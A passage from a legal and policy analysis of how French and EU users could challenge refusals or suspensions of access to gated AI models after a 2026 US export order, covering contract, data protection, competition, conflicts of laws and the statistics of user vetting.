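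If the operator was obeying its government, it can rely on the clause that allows suspension when the law prohibits the service. It may also plead force majeure, an event outside its control that excuses it from performing. Under French law, the company must have been unable to reasonably foresee the event when it signed the contract. In May 2026, few people expected an American export order against a chatbot, but an operator that signs a contract now could hardly argue that such an order was unforeseeable. It could still use the suspension clause, which is an easier defence.

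### When the company never admitted the applicant

Articles 17 to 19 require a contract, so they do not help a consumer who has never had one with the company. An applicant with an ordinary account can rely on that account's terms, but those terms do not entitle the applicant to access a gated tier.

French consumer law forbids a business to refuse to sell a consumer a service without a legitimate reason. This is the refused consumer's most direct argument, though preventing misuse of a hacking tool would normally count as legitimate. The company would have a weaker defence if it had mistaken the applicant for someone else and refused to review its decision. The software firm has no equivalent argument, because since 1996 France has not treated a refusal to supply another business as unlawful in itself.

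Either applicant could still get a French court to hear a claim against the American parent, though enforcing the judgment in California is harder. Article 14 of the French Civil Code lets people domiciled in France sue foreigners there, and Brussels I Recast leaves this rule in place for defendants from outside the EU.

### Challenging an automated refusal

Data protection law gives someone who is refused access the best chance of learning why. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a foreign company that offers services to people in the EU, whether or not they become customers. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The company may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract or the person has consented, but it must still provide human review and a way to contest the result.

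Suppose the consumer uploads a passport and a selfie, software finds that the faces don't match, and the operator refuses the application. The operator can't avoid Article 22 just because a contractor ran the check. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself a decision if another company relies heavily on that score. The same reasoning could apply to an identity-check contractor's score.

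The Court went further in a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, ruling that a person refused because of an automated credit assessment can demand an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. That right is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's refusal to discuss individual verification decisions, at least when software alone makes them.

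The consumer still has to show a significant effect. Losing a hobby tool may not be enough, but a tester who loses paid work has a stronger case. The company can defeat the argument by having a person genuinely review each refusal. The software firm can't use these rights because the GDPR protects people, not companies, but its administrator could if the software rejected the administrator's own passport.

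A successful claim would get the applicant an explanation, a correction or a new decision by a human reviewer, but the GDPR does not require the reviewer to approve the applicant. The applicant can also sue in France for compensation, but must prove actual harm.

### Competition and discrimination

EU competition law forbids a dominant company from abusing its position, and refusing to supply a customer is sometimes an abuse. The customer must first show that the company is dominant. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete with one another, so this will be hard for a firm that can switch to another model within a week. The firm might have a better chance if it defined the market more narrowly, for example as models that can carry out a complete penetration test.

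The firm would then usually have to prove that it could not do business without the model and that the refusal would eliminate competition. In a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the Court of Justice relaxed this test for platforms that their owners built for use with other companies' products. A software firm that connects to an operator's API could try to rely on that ruling. The Court also accepted that an owner can refuse access if it would endanger the platform's security, and an AI company would argue that it does.

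A competition case would be most promising if the operator cut off a rival but kept serving similar firms that did not compete with it. An authority could then order the operator to restore access and fine it. A full investigation takes years, though the authority can order temporary measures in urgent cases.

Whether a refusal of service is unlawful discrimination depends on which characteristic the company used. EU rules on ethnic discrimination expressly exclude differences of treatment based on nationality. French criminal law, however, covers refusals based on belonging or not belonging to a nation, so refusing Chinese citizens in Lyon would be risky. Whether a US order could excuse such a refusal depends on how the conflict between US and French law is resolved. Anthropic's ownership rule is harder to challenge because it concerns who controls a company.

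The EU's Geo-blocking Regulation prevents companies from treating customers differently by member state in some cases. A company that sells an online service to Germans generally can't refuse to sell it to a French consumer because they live in France. The regulation also protects businesses, but only when they buy for their own use, so it would not help a software firm that passes the model on to its customers. It doesn't require a company that serves only Americans to offer its service in Europe.

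### Complaining to a regulator

A complaint to a regulator costs much less than a lawsuit, and the regulator can demand documents that a user will never see. But a complaint to the EU's AI Office about refused access is unlikely to succeed, because refusing access does not in itself break the AI Act.

| French body | Useful complaint | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| CNIL, the data protection authority | An automated refusal without explanation or review | Order compliance or impose fines, usually with the Irish regulator in the lead |
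| DGCCRF, the consumer authority | Unfair terms or refused refunds | Investigate, order the company to comply and seek penalties |
| Autorité de la concurrence | Abuse of a dominant position | Order temporary measures or supply, and impose fines |
| Défenseur des droits, the rights ombudsman | Discrimination | Investigate, mediate and make recommendations |

The Irish regulator normally leads on data protection because Anthropic and OpenAI handle Europeans' data through their Irish subsidiaries. This can add months to a complaint. Regulators also choose which complaints to prioritize, and they rarely prioritize one person's complaint about a failed selfie check. A few hundred similar complaints would probably get more attention.

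### Collecting on a judgment

A French judgment against the Irish subsidiary is fairly easy to enforce because, under Brussels I Recast, the winner can take it to the Irish enforcement authorities without first asking an Irish court to approve it. If the subsidiary has little money in France, the winner may also be able to seize what French customers owe the subsidiary. An operator that wants to keep selling in Europe will usually pay a modest award without being forced to.

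An order to restore access is harder to enforce, because the model may run on the parent's servers in the United States and the bailiff can't switch the account back on. The French court can put pressure on the company by adding a daily penalty, which the user can collect in Ireland once a court has fixed the final amount.

The user would have to go to an American court to enforce a judgment against the parent. The United States and the EU have no treaty in force on recognising each other's judgments, so state law decides whether to recognise one. California's statute covers judgments for money but excludes fines and penalties. Its courts may also refuse to recognise a judgment if the claimant's residence was the only link to France, which is all that Article 14 requires. Arbitration awards are easier to enforce abroad, because France, Ireland and the United States all belong to the 1958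 New York Convention on enforcing them. The arbitration clause that keeps the software firm out of a French court would at least help the firm collect if it won.

### The Legion lawsuit

When a government order causes the cut-off, a suit against the company does not target the decision-maker. Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic, sued the US government on 23 June 2026, while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline. Anthropic was not a party to the suit. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) describes Legion as a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada.

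Legion was building Fable 5 into its products and claimed a "contractual right and license" to use it, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It described the harm from the suspension as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", because a company that fell behind could not catch up later. That was a strong claim about a model that had been on sale for three days, though a court would also have had to consider how long the suspension might last.

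TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* (2026) quotes the complaint's statement that "Anthropic took no independent action to restrict Legion's access". The statement helped Legion, which had to show that the government had caused its loss in order to sue it. The same statement would hurt a customer in Lyon who sued Anthropic, because it supports the company's defence that it had no choice.

Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. It also relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts strike down unlawful or arbitrary decisions by US agencies. It asked the federal court in Washington to set the order aside and to block it in the meantime with a preliminary injunction.

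Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion then dropped the case. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes one of Legion's lawyers as saying the question was whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No court answered that question. Legion might have argued that the dispute was still live because Commerce could reimpose the controls, but a small company that has its model back has little reason to pay to argue that.

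Anthropic had the most direct interest in a court ruling but chose to negotiate. HSF Kramer suggests that negotiation may work better than litigation for other companies too. Anthropic got Fable 5 back in 18 days, and a court could hardly have acted faster. But without a ruling, customers have no precedent to rely on.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

The strongest argument against the order is that export law covers things that leave the country or are transferred to foreigners, and a user of Fable 5 never receives the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the deemed export rule requires a "release" of technology. In 2016 the Commerce Department said that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access is not one. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

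The rules on ordinary software support the same conclusion. Programmers write source code, which a computer turns into object code it can run. Giving source code to a foreigner in the United States can be an export, but giving them object code is not, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The government could argue that a chat with Fable 5 is an export because foreign users might copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. But if the possibility of reconstructing source code doesn't make sharing object code this way an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of imitation should make a chat one.

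Rozenshtein notes that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The vote also suggests that many legislators did not think Commerce already had that power, though they sometimes pass a law merely to remove doubt.

The government has a better argument about the answers. Text that Fable 5 sends to Lyon crosses a border, and US rules can treat information as controlled technology if it is necessary for developing or using a controlled item. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, written before the June order, argues that it makes no difference whether a human or a machine wrote the information. The Law Reform Institute had tested models from four American developers, and each model produced information that probably fell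 under arms-export rules for at least one category of weapons or military equipment. The testers asked plain questions without tricks, but did not build anything to check the answers.

On this view the company is the exporter, since it decides who may use the model and what safeguards to apply. It could be liable for a civil penalty even if a user had tricked the model. *Harvard Law Review* replies that Lutnick's letter, which imposed a licence requirement on the two models themselves, did not mention individual answers or say which controlled items they might help someone develop. The argument about answers could justify requiring a licence before Fable 5 explains a missile part to a foreigner, but it is a poor reason to stop the Lyon firm from using the model to write invoices.

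Commerce would therefore have needed to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the harmless ones. The company and the government disagreed about this in June.

Legion's argument that no export classification covers cloud-hosted models is weaker than it sounds. The Biden administration had created a classification for model weights, which the Trump administration withdrew in May 2025, but the military intelligence rule that Lutnick cited can apply to any item covered by the export regulations, even one with no specific classification. Commerce still had to establish that remote use is an export. The weights are much easier to bring under the rules, so the order's legal basis was strongest for foreign Anthropic employees who had access to the weights.

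The letter's stated reason, the risk from a few countries' military intelligence services, is also a poor justification for its worldwide scope. Gizmodo reports that cybersecurity concerns and the White House's conversation with Amazon prompted the letter, which mentioned neither. A government lawyer could reply that a hostile agency can hide behind a customer in any country, but that would support checks on suspicious customers more easily than a ban on all foreigners.

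Some objections concern fairness more than legal power. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* accepts that "is informed" letters are not new but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The Cato Institute (2026) complained that almost nobody had expected it. The R Street Institute called it the mandatory preclearance that the president's executive order had disclaimed ten days earlier. R Street's objection is fair as political criticism, but it is legally weak because an executive order can't repeal the powers that Congress gave Commerce.

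The order probably went beyond the existing rules for ordinary remote users, but a court might not have decided that question. The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's work under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the part on judicial review. Legion could have argued that the exemption does not protect actions the Act never authorised. It would then have had to show that Commerce had plainly exceeded its powers, a kind of claim that the Supreme Court said in 2025 rarely succeeds.

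It is also hard to predict how closely judges would examine a national-security claim. In August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic over the Pentagon's separate decision to label it a supply-chain risk. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described the government's supporting record as "slim". In September a divided appeals court in Washington ruled the other way in a parallel case, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Those cases concerned other statutes, but Legion had sued in Washington, where the appeals court's approach would have carried more weight than the California court's.

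### Could the Lyon firm have sued in Washington?

A foreign company can sue in an American court without having an office there. The Lyon firm could have shown that it lost a service because of the order and would get it back if a judge set the order aside. After showing this, it would have been in a worse position than Legion.

As an American company, Legion could bring constitutional claims, for example that the government had interfered with its freedom of speech or taken away its access without due process. But the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, and a foreign company generally needs a substantial connection to the United States before it can claim due process. Judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act is probably unavailable too, so the Lyon firm would be left with the narrow argument that Commerce had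 exceeded its statutory authority, in a case that would cost far more than a year's subscription.

A firm with a real American subsidiary that used the model would have better prospects. A firm without one would do better to support an American customer or trade association that is already suing. A victory would normally lift the order but not compensate for business lost while the order was in force.

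The firm could also sue Anthropic in California, but the company would invoke the arbitration and suspension clauses. The contract allows what the company did, and the firm could not get around it in an American court.

### What better contract terms can and cannot do

Much of the advice after June was about preparing for the next cut-off. The law firm Baker McKenzie recommended that companies plan for a model to become unavailable, build in alternatives where they can afford to, and know which staff could keep using it under a nationality restriction. A contract can make such a plan cheaper.

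The Lyon firm should ask for:

- notice and reasons, unless the law forbids them;
- a refund for the unused period and a right to leave at once;
- continued access to an older model that the order does not cover;
- time to retrieve its data, prompts and settings;
- a higher limit on liability when the operator suspends it by mistake.

A customer could also ask for a quick outside review of suspensions the company chose to impose, and for disputes to be heard in the EU. These terms would help most with a false fraud alert or a misread ownership record, since the company can correct its own mistake. A consumer can't negotiate these terms and a small firm may not do much better, but a ministry or a large group of hospitals buying together might be able to.

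An order from the operator's government is harder to cover in a contract. The operator can promise to apply for an export licence on the customer's behalf or to challenge the order in court, but the customer would probably stay offline in the meantime. It can also agree to pay compensation. But it can't promise to keep the service running if its own country's law forbids it, and a French judge who ordered it to do so could at most impose financial penalties for disobeying.

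Buyers of important software sometimes have a third party hold a copy of the code and release it to them if the supplier stops serving them. This would not solve the problem for a gated model, because releasing the weights to a firm in Lyon is an export even on the narrowest reading of American law. The third party would need the same licence that the operator had failed to get.

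## When two countries' laws conflict

An American operator can promise to keep its AI model online for a hospital in Lisbon. If the US government then forbids the service, the operator must break either its promise or American law. It will almost always break the promise, because US officials can prosecute its managers and shut down its business.

Often one country's law is merely stricter than the other's, and a company can obey both by following the stricter rule. The laws truly conflict only when a company can't obey one without breaking the other. The US Supreme Court made this distinction in 1993, in a case against London reinsurers accused of conspiring to restrict the insurance available to American businesses. British law allowed the conduct but didn't require it, so the reinsurers could have obeyed both countries' laws.

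By that test, the June 2026 suspension created few true conflicts. The US government forbade Anthropic to serve a software firm in Lyon, but no French or EU law required Anthropic to serve it. True conflicts arise when the user's state forbids something the home state demands, such as sorting people by nationality or handing over their records. They also arise when a foreign regulator has a legal right to test a model that the home state won't let the company export.

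### Nationality checks and discrimination law

Canadian companies faced conflicting laws long before AI operators did. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US State Department's export rules for military technology, still apply after that technology leaves the United States. A Canadian factory that received American designs had to keep them from employees with certain other nationalities unless the State Department approved their access.

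General Motors of Canada sent home workers in a division that made military vehicles because they held foreign citizenship, though all were Canadian citizens or landed immigrants. Six of them complained of discrimination, and Ontario's human rights commission brokered a settlement, according to Canadian HR Reporter. Canadian Lawyer's *Right v. Might*, apparently describing the same dispute, says it lasted five years and the workers returned to other assignments or to jobs with less access to information. The settlement therefore left the American restriction in place.

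In Quebec, a man born in Haiti who had been a Canadian citizen for almost 30 years complained that Bell Helicopter had refused him an internship because of the same rules. Fredericks (2008) reports that Bell reached an agreement with him that January. Quebec's human rights commission, quoted in Export Law Blog's *Maple Leaf Rag Over ITAR Continues*, concluded that the rules infringed the province's charter of rights, but it had no power over the State Department.

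Companies usually obeyed American rules over Canadian ones. According to McCarthy Tétrault's *Final U.S. ITAR Rule on Dual- and Third-Country Nationals Raises New Challenges*, they had to risk breaking Canadian anti-discrimination laws and then defend or settle the complaints. The law firm Osler notes that such American requirements often carry the threat of multi-million-dollar fines. A manufacturer that broke the American rules could also lose the American designs it needed for production.

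Canada's highest court later considered how far a foreign government's decision excuses a company. In 2004 Bombardier refused to give flight training in Montreal to Javed Latif, a Canadian citizen of Pakistani origin, because the US Department of Justice had denied him clearance. Latif was a licensed pilot in both Canada and the United States. He and Quebec's human rights commission lost in July 2015 and had to pay costs, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's docket for *Commission des droits de la personne et des droits de la jeunesse*.

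The law firm Emond Harnden explains that the court found too little evidence that the American decision was discriminatory, but warned that companies that blindly comply with discriminatory foreign decisions can still be liable. Latif had no way to find out how US officials had judged him. The Commerce letter of June 2026 would have been much easier to challenge on this point, because it explicitly excluded foreign persons.

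The United States relaxed its arms rules in 2011. The US Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2011) reports that the great majority of commenters disliked the old policy and cited conflicts with foreign human rights laws. A major American industry association also complained that the policy put US companies at a disadvantage. Britain had the same problem as Canada because employment law in both countries strictly limits the use of nationality data, according to Crowell & Moring's *Export Controls*.

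Under the 2011 exemption, a foreign company could screen its employees for risky contacts, such as ties to agents of listed countries, instead of excluding them for citizenship alone. It had to keep records of the screening. When commenters raised concerns about local privacy laws, the US Department of State replied that the records were for government use and not for publication. That hardly answers the objection, since a privacy law may also restrict giving the data to a foreign government.

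An AI operator that sorted its users by nationality would create the same problem for their employers. If Anthropic had kept Fable 5 running for Americans only, a Toronto employer would have had to let its American staff use the model and exclude their Canadian colleagues, although Ontario's Human Rights Code forbids employers to discriminate by citizenship. Ontario could easily have enforced the Code against the employer, whose offices and staff are in the province. Anthropic avoided this by switching the models off for everyone.

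In France, refusing a customer a service because of nationality can be a crime. French law excuses acts that the law requires, but a French court would probably not count a letter from the US Commerce Department as law. But a subsidiary in Paris would be much easier to prosecute than the engineers in California who blocked the account.

An operator needs a legal basis under the GDPR even to ask for a user's nationality. A legal obligation can be that basis, but only if it comes from EU law or the law of a member state, so an American order doesn't qualify. The operator would instead have to argue that its interest in obeying the order outweighed the user's interests. It might succeed if it recorded only whether the user was eligible and then deleted the passport image.

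Neither the timing nor the wording of a change in Anthropic's privacy policy supports HSF Kramer's inference from it that the company was preparing to screen users by citizenship. ConductAtlas, an archive that compares versions of company policies, shows that Anthropic published the new text on 8 June, four days before the order. The changes cover identity documents and the information on them but don't mention citizenship, though a passport shows it.

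An Anthropic spokesperson said the identity checks were "unrelated to the Fable or Mythos rollout" and applied to a small group of users with flagged accounts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. The policy would have been little help in June because Anthropic accepts driving licences, which often don't show nationality, and a French passport doesn't show whether its holder has an American green card. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* also limits the change to consumer accounts, which excludes the employees of business customers, whose nationality Anthropic would find hardest to check.

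### Demands for users' records

Operators hold records of who their foreign users are and what they asked the model, and both interest police and intelligence agencies. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever it stores the data. The Act covers companies that offer the public computer storage or processing, which probably includes AI operators. Investigators normally need a judge's warrant for the content of messages but can get basic identity records more easily.

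Article 48 of the GDPR, by contrast, makes a foreign demand for personal data enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty under which American investigators ask the Irish authorities to obtain the data. A company may still be able to send the data on other grounds, including public interests that EU law recognises, so a warrant doesn't always create a conflict. When no such ground applies, a company that refuses risks contempt of court in the United States, and one that complies risks a European fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

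Article 32 of the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, protects non-personal data that a cloud provider holds in the EU, which can include a hospital's description of its own network. The provider must try to prevent foreign governments from accessing this data when that access would break EU or national law. If no treaty covers a demand, the provider may comply only if the demand is specific and proportionate and a court in the demanding country can hear the provider's objections. It must also warn the customer, unless a warning would undermine a criminal investigation.

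Much of this protection depends on where the data is stored. Anthropic tells consumers that it transfers their personal data to servers in the United States. American investigators can then serve a warrant on the parent company, whose staff can retrieve the records without involving anyone in Dublin. Article 32 does not cover non-personal data held on those servers. The EU's standard contract for sending personal data abroad provides some protection. It requires the recipient to give notice of government demands where the law allows and to challenge those it has good reason to think unlawful.

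American law therefore usually prevails when the United States demands a particular user's records. European regulators have more influence before the data leave Europe. In 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Facebook users' data to the United States without adequate protection against American surveillance. The fine covered the transfers as a whole, and the regulator did not have to prove that Meta had complied with any particular American demand.

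The 2018 CLOUD Act has a special procedure for objecting when disclosure would break another country's law, but only if that country has an agreement with the United States. Britain has one. In April 2025, Microsoft wrote that the Act "guarantees our right to object" to demands for European data that conflict with EU law, but this overstated the protection because the EU had no agreement at the time. Without one, a provider can still ask an American judge to weigh Europe's interests, but the judge may order disclosure anyway.

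Operators can also volunteer information to governments. ConductAtlas shows that Anthropic's new policy allows it to give them personal data when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm or deal with illegal activity. Commerce also made reporting malicious activity a condition of lifting the June order. A security tester in Lyon whose legitimate work looks like an attack may worry more about such a report than about a warrant, because no judge has to approve the report.

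### Orders to cut off users or keep a model from a regulator

A cut-off order creates a true conflict of laws only if someone in the user's country can lawfully order the company to keep providing access. Even if a French judge gave that order, Anthropic would obey an American ban, because people responsible for breaking US export law can go to prison, while the judge could mainly impose financial penalties on the company.

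The EU has a stronger claim when it wants to test a model sold in Europe, because the AI Act gives the AI Office that power. If the June order had still been in force in August, when the European Commission gained its enforcement powers, Anthropic would have needed an American licence to comply with an AI Office demand for access to Mythos 5. The order would have required one because the office's staff are foreign persons.

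Anthropic would probably have followed US law and kept the model from the testers, and the Commission could have fined it or kept the model off the European market. A company that earned enough in Europe would have a strong reason to lobby Washington for a licence, which gives the EU some influence over Washington's decision.

The two sides could often avoid this outcome. If Washington objected only to sending the weights abroad, the AI Office might accept testing through an API. It might also let American staff run its tests while its own experts watched. Either arrangement would make it harder to inspect the model's internal workings, but the testers could still learn whether the model would help with a cyberattack.

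Britain's dispute in September did not involve conflicting laws. Its AI Security Institute had no legal right to test new models, so developers could withhold them at Washington's request without breaking British law.

The AI Office could face much the same problem with a Chinese operator. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. If a model's weights and logs were stored in Shanghai and the AI Office counted as a law enforcement body, the operator would need that approval before handing them over.

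### Blocking statutes

Some governments forbid companies to obey certain foreign laws. The EU's blocking statute, adopted in 1996, prohibits EU companies from complying with the foreign laws listed in its annex, bars courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on those laws, and lets companies sue for losses caused by those laws. A company can ask the Commission for permission to comply if disobeying a listed law would seriously damage the company.

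The annex lists American measures on Cuba and Iran but not the export-control law that Commerce used against Anthropic, so the statute had no effect in June. The Commission can add laws to the annex, but the European Parliament and the member governments normally have two months to object, and the suspension lasted only 18 days.

Even with a longer list, Anthropic's Irish subsidiary could not have kept Fable 5 online, because the American parent controls the models. The statute binds companies incorporated in the EU, so the subsidiary would have had a duty to ignore the order. At best, customers might have had a new claim for compensation.

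A case about telephone lines shows how the statute works when a European company does control the service. In 2018 Telekom Deutschland cancelled its contracts with the German branch of Bank Melli Iran after the United States restored sanctions on the bank. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that the bank could rely on the blocking statute in a German court. If the evidence suggested that Telekom was obeying the sanctions, Telekom would have to prove it had another reason for cancelling. But judges also had to consider whether keeping the contracts would cause the company disproportionate losses, and its corporate group earned about half its turnover in the United States.

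A French law restricts giving foreign authorities commercial or technical information for use as evidence, except through treaty channels. The US Supreme Court held in 1987 that this law does not stop American judges from ordering disclosure. Judges do consider the law when deciding whether to order disclosure, so an operator can cite it to argue for a delay or a narrower request.

### Exemptions agreed between governments

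The arms rules suggest that negotiation works better than defiance, though it is slow. They let the State Department approve access for foreign companies' employees who are nationals only of NATO or EU countries, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland. A similar exemption in the June letter would have let Legion's Canadian developers and a French engineer in California keep their access, assuming none of them held another passport, but a developer in Nairobi would still have lost access.

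An exemption by country would still have required Anthropic to ask for users' nationalities, which it had no quick way to check. An exemption for approved employers would have been easier to apply, because an operator usually knows which organisation pays for an account. Commerce chose this approach on 26 June, when it let listed organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5. If Washington and its allies had agreed on a list of hospitals and power companies beforehand, those organisations could have kept their access on the first night.

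But governments may protect their own staff first. Canadian Lawyer notes that Canada and the United States reached agreements covering dual citizens in Canada's defence department, but none for employees of Canadian companies. In a similar deal on AI, ministries might get exemptions years before a private clinic did.

### Local subsidiaries and local servers

Under export law, a model running in Frankfurt may be more exposed to American orders than one running in Virginia, although many customers assume the opposite. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if no software or technology is transferred. An operator serving Lyon from Virginia could rely on those opinions. Moving the weights to Frankfurt, however, would mean sending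 them out of the country, which is an export in the ordinary sense.

Besides shipments from the United States, the letter covered re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country, according to Mayer Brown. The outcome therefore depends more on who controls the servers than on where they are.

| Arrangement | Can American investigators get the records? | Would the June letter have stopped the service? |
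|---|---|---|
| A US company stores European records in Europe but runs the model in the US | Yes, if the parent can retrieve them | Yes |
| A US company runs the model in its own European data centre | Yes, if the parent can retrieve them | Yes, since the parent would have to obey |
| A European company runs a copy it received before the order | Usually only through European authorities, unless it also does business in the US | Unclear: continuing to use an existing copy may not be a new transfer |

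A European company with its own copy of the model offers the best protection, but an American operator has good reasons not to provide one. The weights could be stolen from one more place, and the operator could no longer cut off a dangerous user by itself. Even with its own copy, the European company might voluntarily shut the model down if it had American customers, as Telekom cut off the Iranian bank's phone lines.

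Encryption doesn't fully solve the records problem either. A hospital can encrypt stored files with a key that only it holds, but a question has to be decrypted before the model can answer it. Confidential computing, which processes data inside a protected part of a chip, can hide the question even from the company that owns the server. It would also hide the activity that operators monitor to catch attackers, so operators may be unwilling to offer it for their most dangerous models.

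### What Microsoft promised Europe

In April 2025 Microsoft made the best-known promise to resist orders to cut off foreign customers. It said that if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, it would "promptly and vigorously contest such a measure", in court if necessary. It also promised to have a board made up only of European nationals oversee its European data centres, and to store back-up copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it ever had to stop.

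Microsoft's contracts with the European Commission and Europe's national governments make its promise to fight legally binding, so a hospital that buys its own software may have no right to enforce that promise. Microsoft also promises compensation if it discloses customers' data in breach of EU law, but not if a service goes offline. As worded, the back-up plan applies when a court requires a suspension, but Commerce cut off Fable 5 with a letter from a cabinet secretary.

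A cut-off can also be too narrow to count as suspending cloud operations in Europe. In May 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, whom the United States had sanctioned, lost access to his Microsoft email. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court itself.

For the same reason, Microsoft's promise would probably not have helped a European customer who used Anthropic's models through Microsoft's cloud in June. The rest of the cloud was still working, and the order concerned another company's product. The code in Switzerland is Microsoft's, so European partners could not have used it to restore Fable 5.

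A similar promise from Anthropic might have led to a ruling on whether remote use is an export, but a lawsuit might have harmed the talks that brought Fable 5 back. Winning in court also helps only if the government obeys the ruling, a concern that the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2025) raised about Microsoft's promise.

An operator can more safely promise things it still controls. It can promise to keep fewer records, report how often governments demand them, and warn customers as soon as it receives an order, unless the law forbids this. On 12 June, an immediate warning would have given the hospital in Lisbon up to four and a half hours to save its work and switch to another model, if someone was on duty there late that Friday night.

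## Whether approving users makes anyone safer

Refusing a hospital access to an AI model is justified only if the same checks keep the model from attackers, or delay them long enough for defenders to repair their systems. The hospital goes without the model whether or not the checks work. By December 2026 there was some evidence on how much the checks protected such hospitals.

### What a check can prove

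An operator can check a user's nationality, location, ownership, employer or purpose. These facts differ in how easy they are to prove and in how closely they relate to misuse.

| Fact checked | What an operator can establish | What stays uncertain | Link to the risk of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Citizenship, from a passport | Other citizenships, and who else uses the account | Weak: nearly all citizens of any country are harmless |
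| Location | Where a connection seems to come from | Where the person really is | Weak, though sanctions law may require the check |
| Ownership | Registered shareholders | Hidden owners and informal control | Strong for companies a hostile state can compel, weak for ordinary crime |
| Employer | That an organisation exists and vouches for the user | Dishonest staff and stolen logins | Moderate: a hospital has a network to defend and a reputation to lose |
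| Purpose | A stated plan, and later whether requests fit it | What the user intends before starting | Strong, but the best evidence comes after approval |

US export restrictions depend mostly on the recipient's nationality and location. According to Just Security, the same technical answer might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, trigger the deemed export rule for a South African in the United States, and be illegal to give to a Russian in Russia. It adds that users have "every incentive and ability to misrepresent" these facts. Even when users tell the truth, their nationality and location reveal little about whether they plan a crime such as extorting a clinic.

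In security work, the difference between a test and an attack is usually whether the owner of the system agreed to it. An operator could check this more directly by asking applicants to prove that they control the network they want to test, for example by placing a code on its website. A hospital in Lisbon and a firm in Nairobi could both do this without an American company judging their documents. But someone could still develop an attack on their own network and use it elsewhere, so the operator would also need to monitor what users do.

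### The arithmetic of rare attackers

Suppose 1,000,000 people and organisations apply for a gated model, and 1,000 of them are malicious. A check catches 99% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 1% of the rest. (These numbers are invented to show how the errors add up.)

The check stops 990 attackers and admits 10. It also refuses 9,990 legitimate applicants, about 91% of everyone it turns away. Legitimate applicants outnumber attackers by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the refusals. But the check makes the approved group much safer, with one attacker in about 99,000 users, compared with one in 1,000 applicants.

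| What changes | Attackers stopped | Attackers admitted | Legitimate applicants refused | Legitimate share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 990 | 10 | 9,990 | 91% |
| 10,000 applicants are malicious | 9,900 | 100 | 9,900 | 50% |
| The check catches only half the attackers | 500 | 500 | 9,990 | 95% |
| The check wrongly refuses 5% | 990 | 10 | 49,950 | 98% |
| The check wrongly refuses 0.1% | 990 | 10 | 999 | 50% |

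When attackers are this rare, a refusal is weak evidence that an applicant is dangerous, and this is a strong argument for allowing appeals. If a second review corrected nine out of ten wrongful refusals and mistakenly admitted 1% of the attackers it reviewed, it would restore access to 8,991 legitimate applicants and let in about 10 more attackers. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much damage each attacker could do with the model.

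The 99% catch rate is also optimistic. A spy agency can supply its staff with real passports and a real company, so the 10 attackers who get through may well be the most capable ones. Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have nearly a 10% chance of getting in.

### When the checker knows foreign applicants poorly

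An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 900,000 legitimate applicants come from countries whose documents the operator knows well, and the operator wrongly refuses 0.5% of them, or 4,500. Another 100,000 come from countries whose documents it knows poorly, and it wrongly refuses 5.5% of them, or 5,500. The overall error rate is 1%, but the smaller group, a tenth of the applicants, receives more than half of the wrongful refusals.

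Such differences can arise without hostility. A passport and a company register may not match because two offices converted the same name from another alphabet differently. A reviewer in California may recognise an American security certificate but not its Kenyan equivalent. National agencies could reduce these errors by vouching for local organisations, as they would under some of the proposals for shared administration.

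Operators also have a financial reason to refuse foreigners they could have checked. Suppose all the customers in a small country bring in $200,000 a year, and serving them carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $500 million penalty. The expected penalty is $500,000, so the operator does better by leaving the country, even if almost every customer there is honest.

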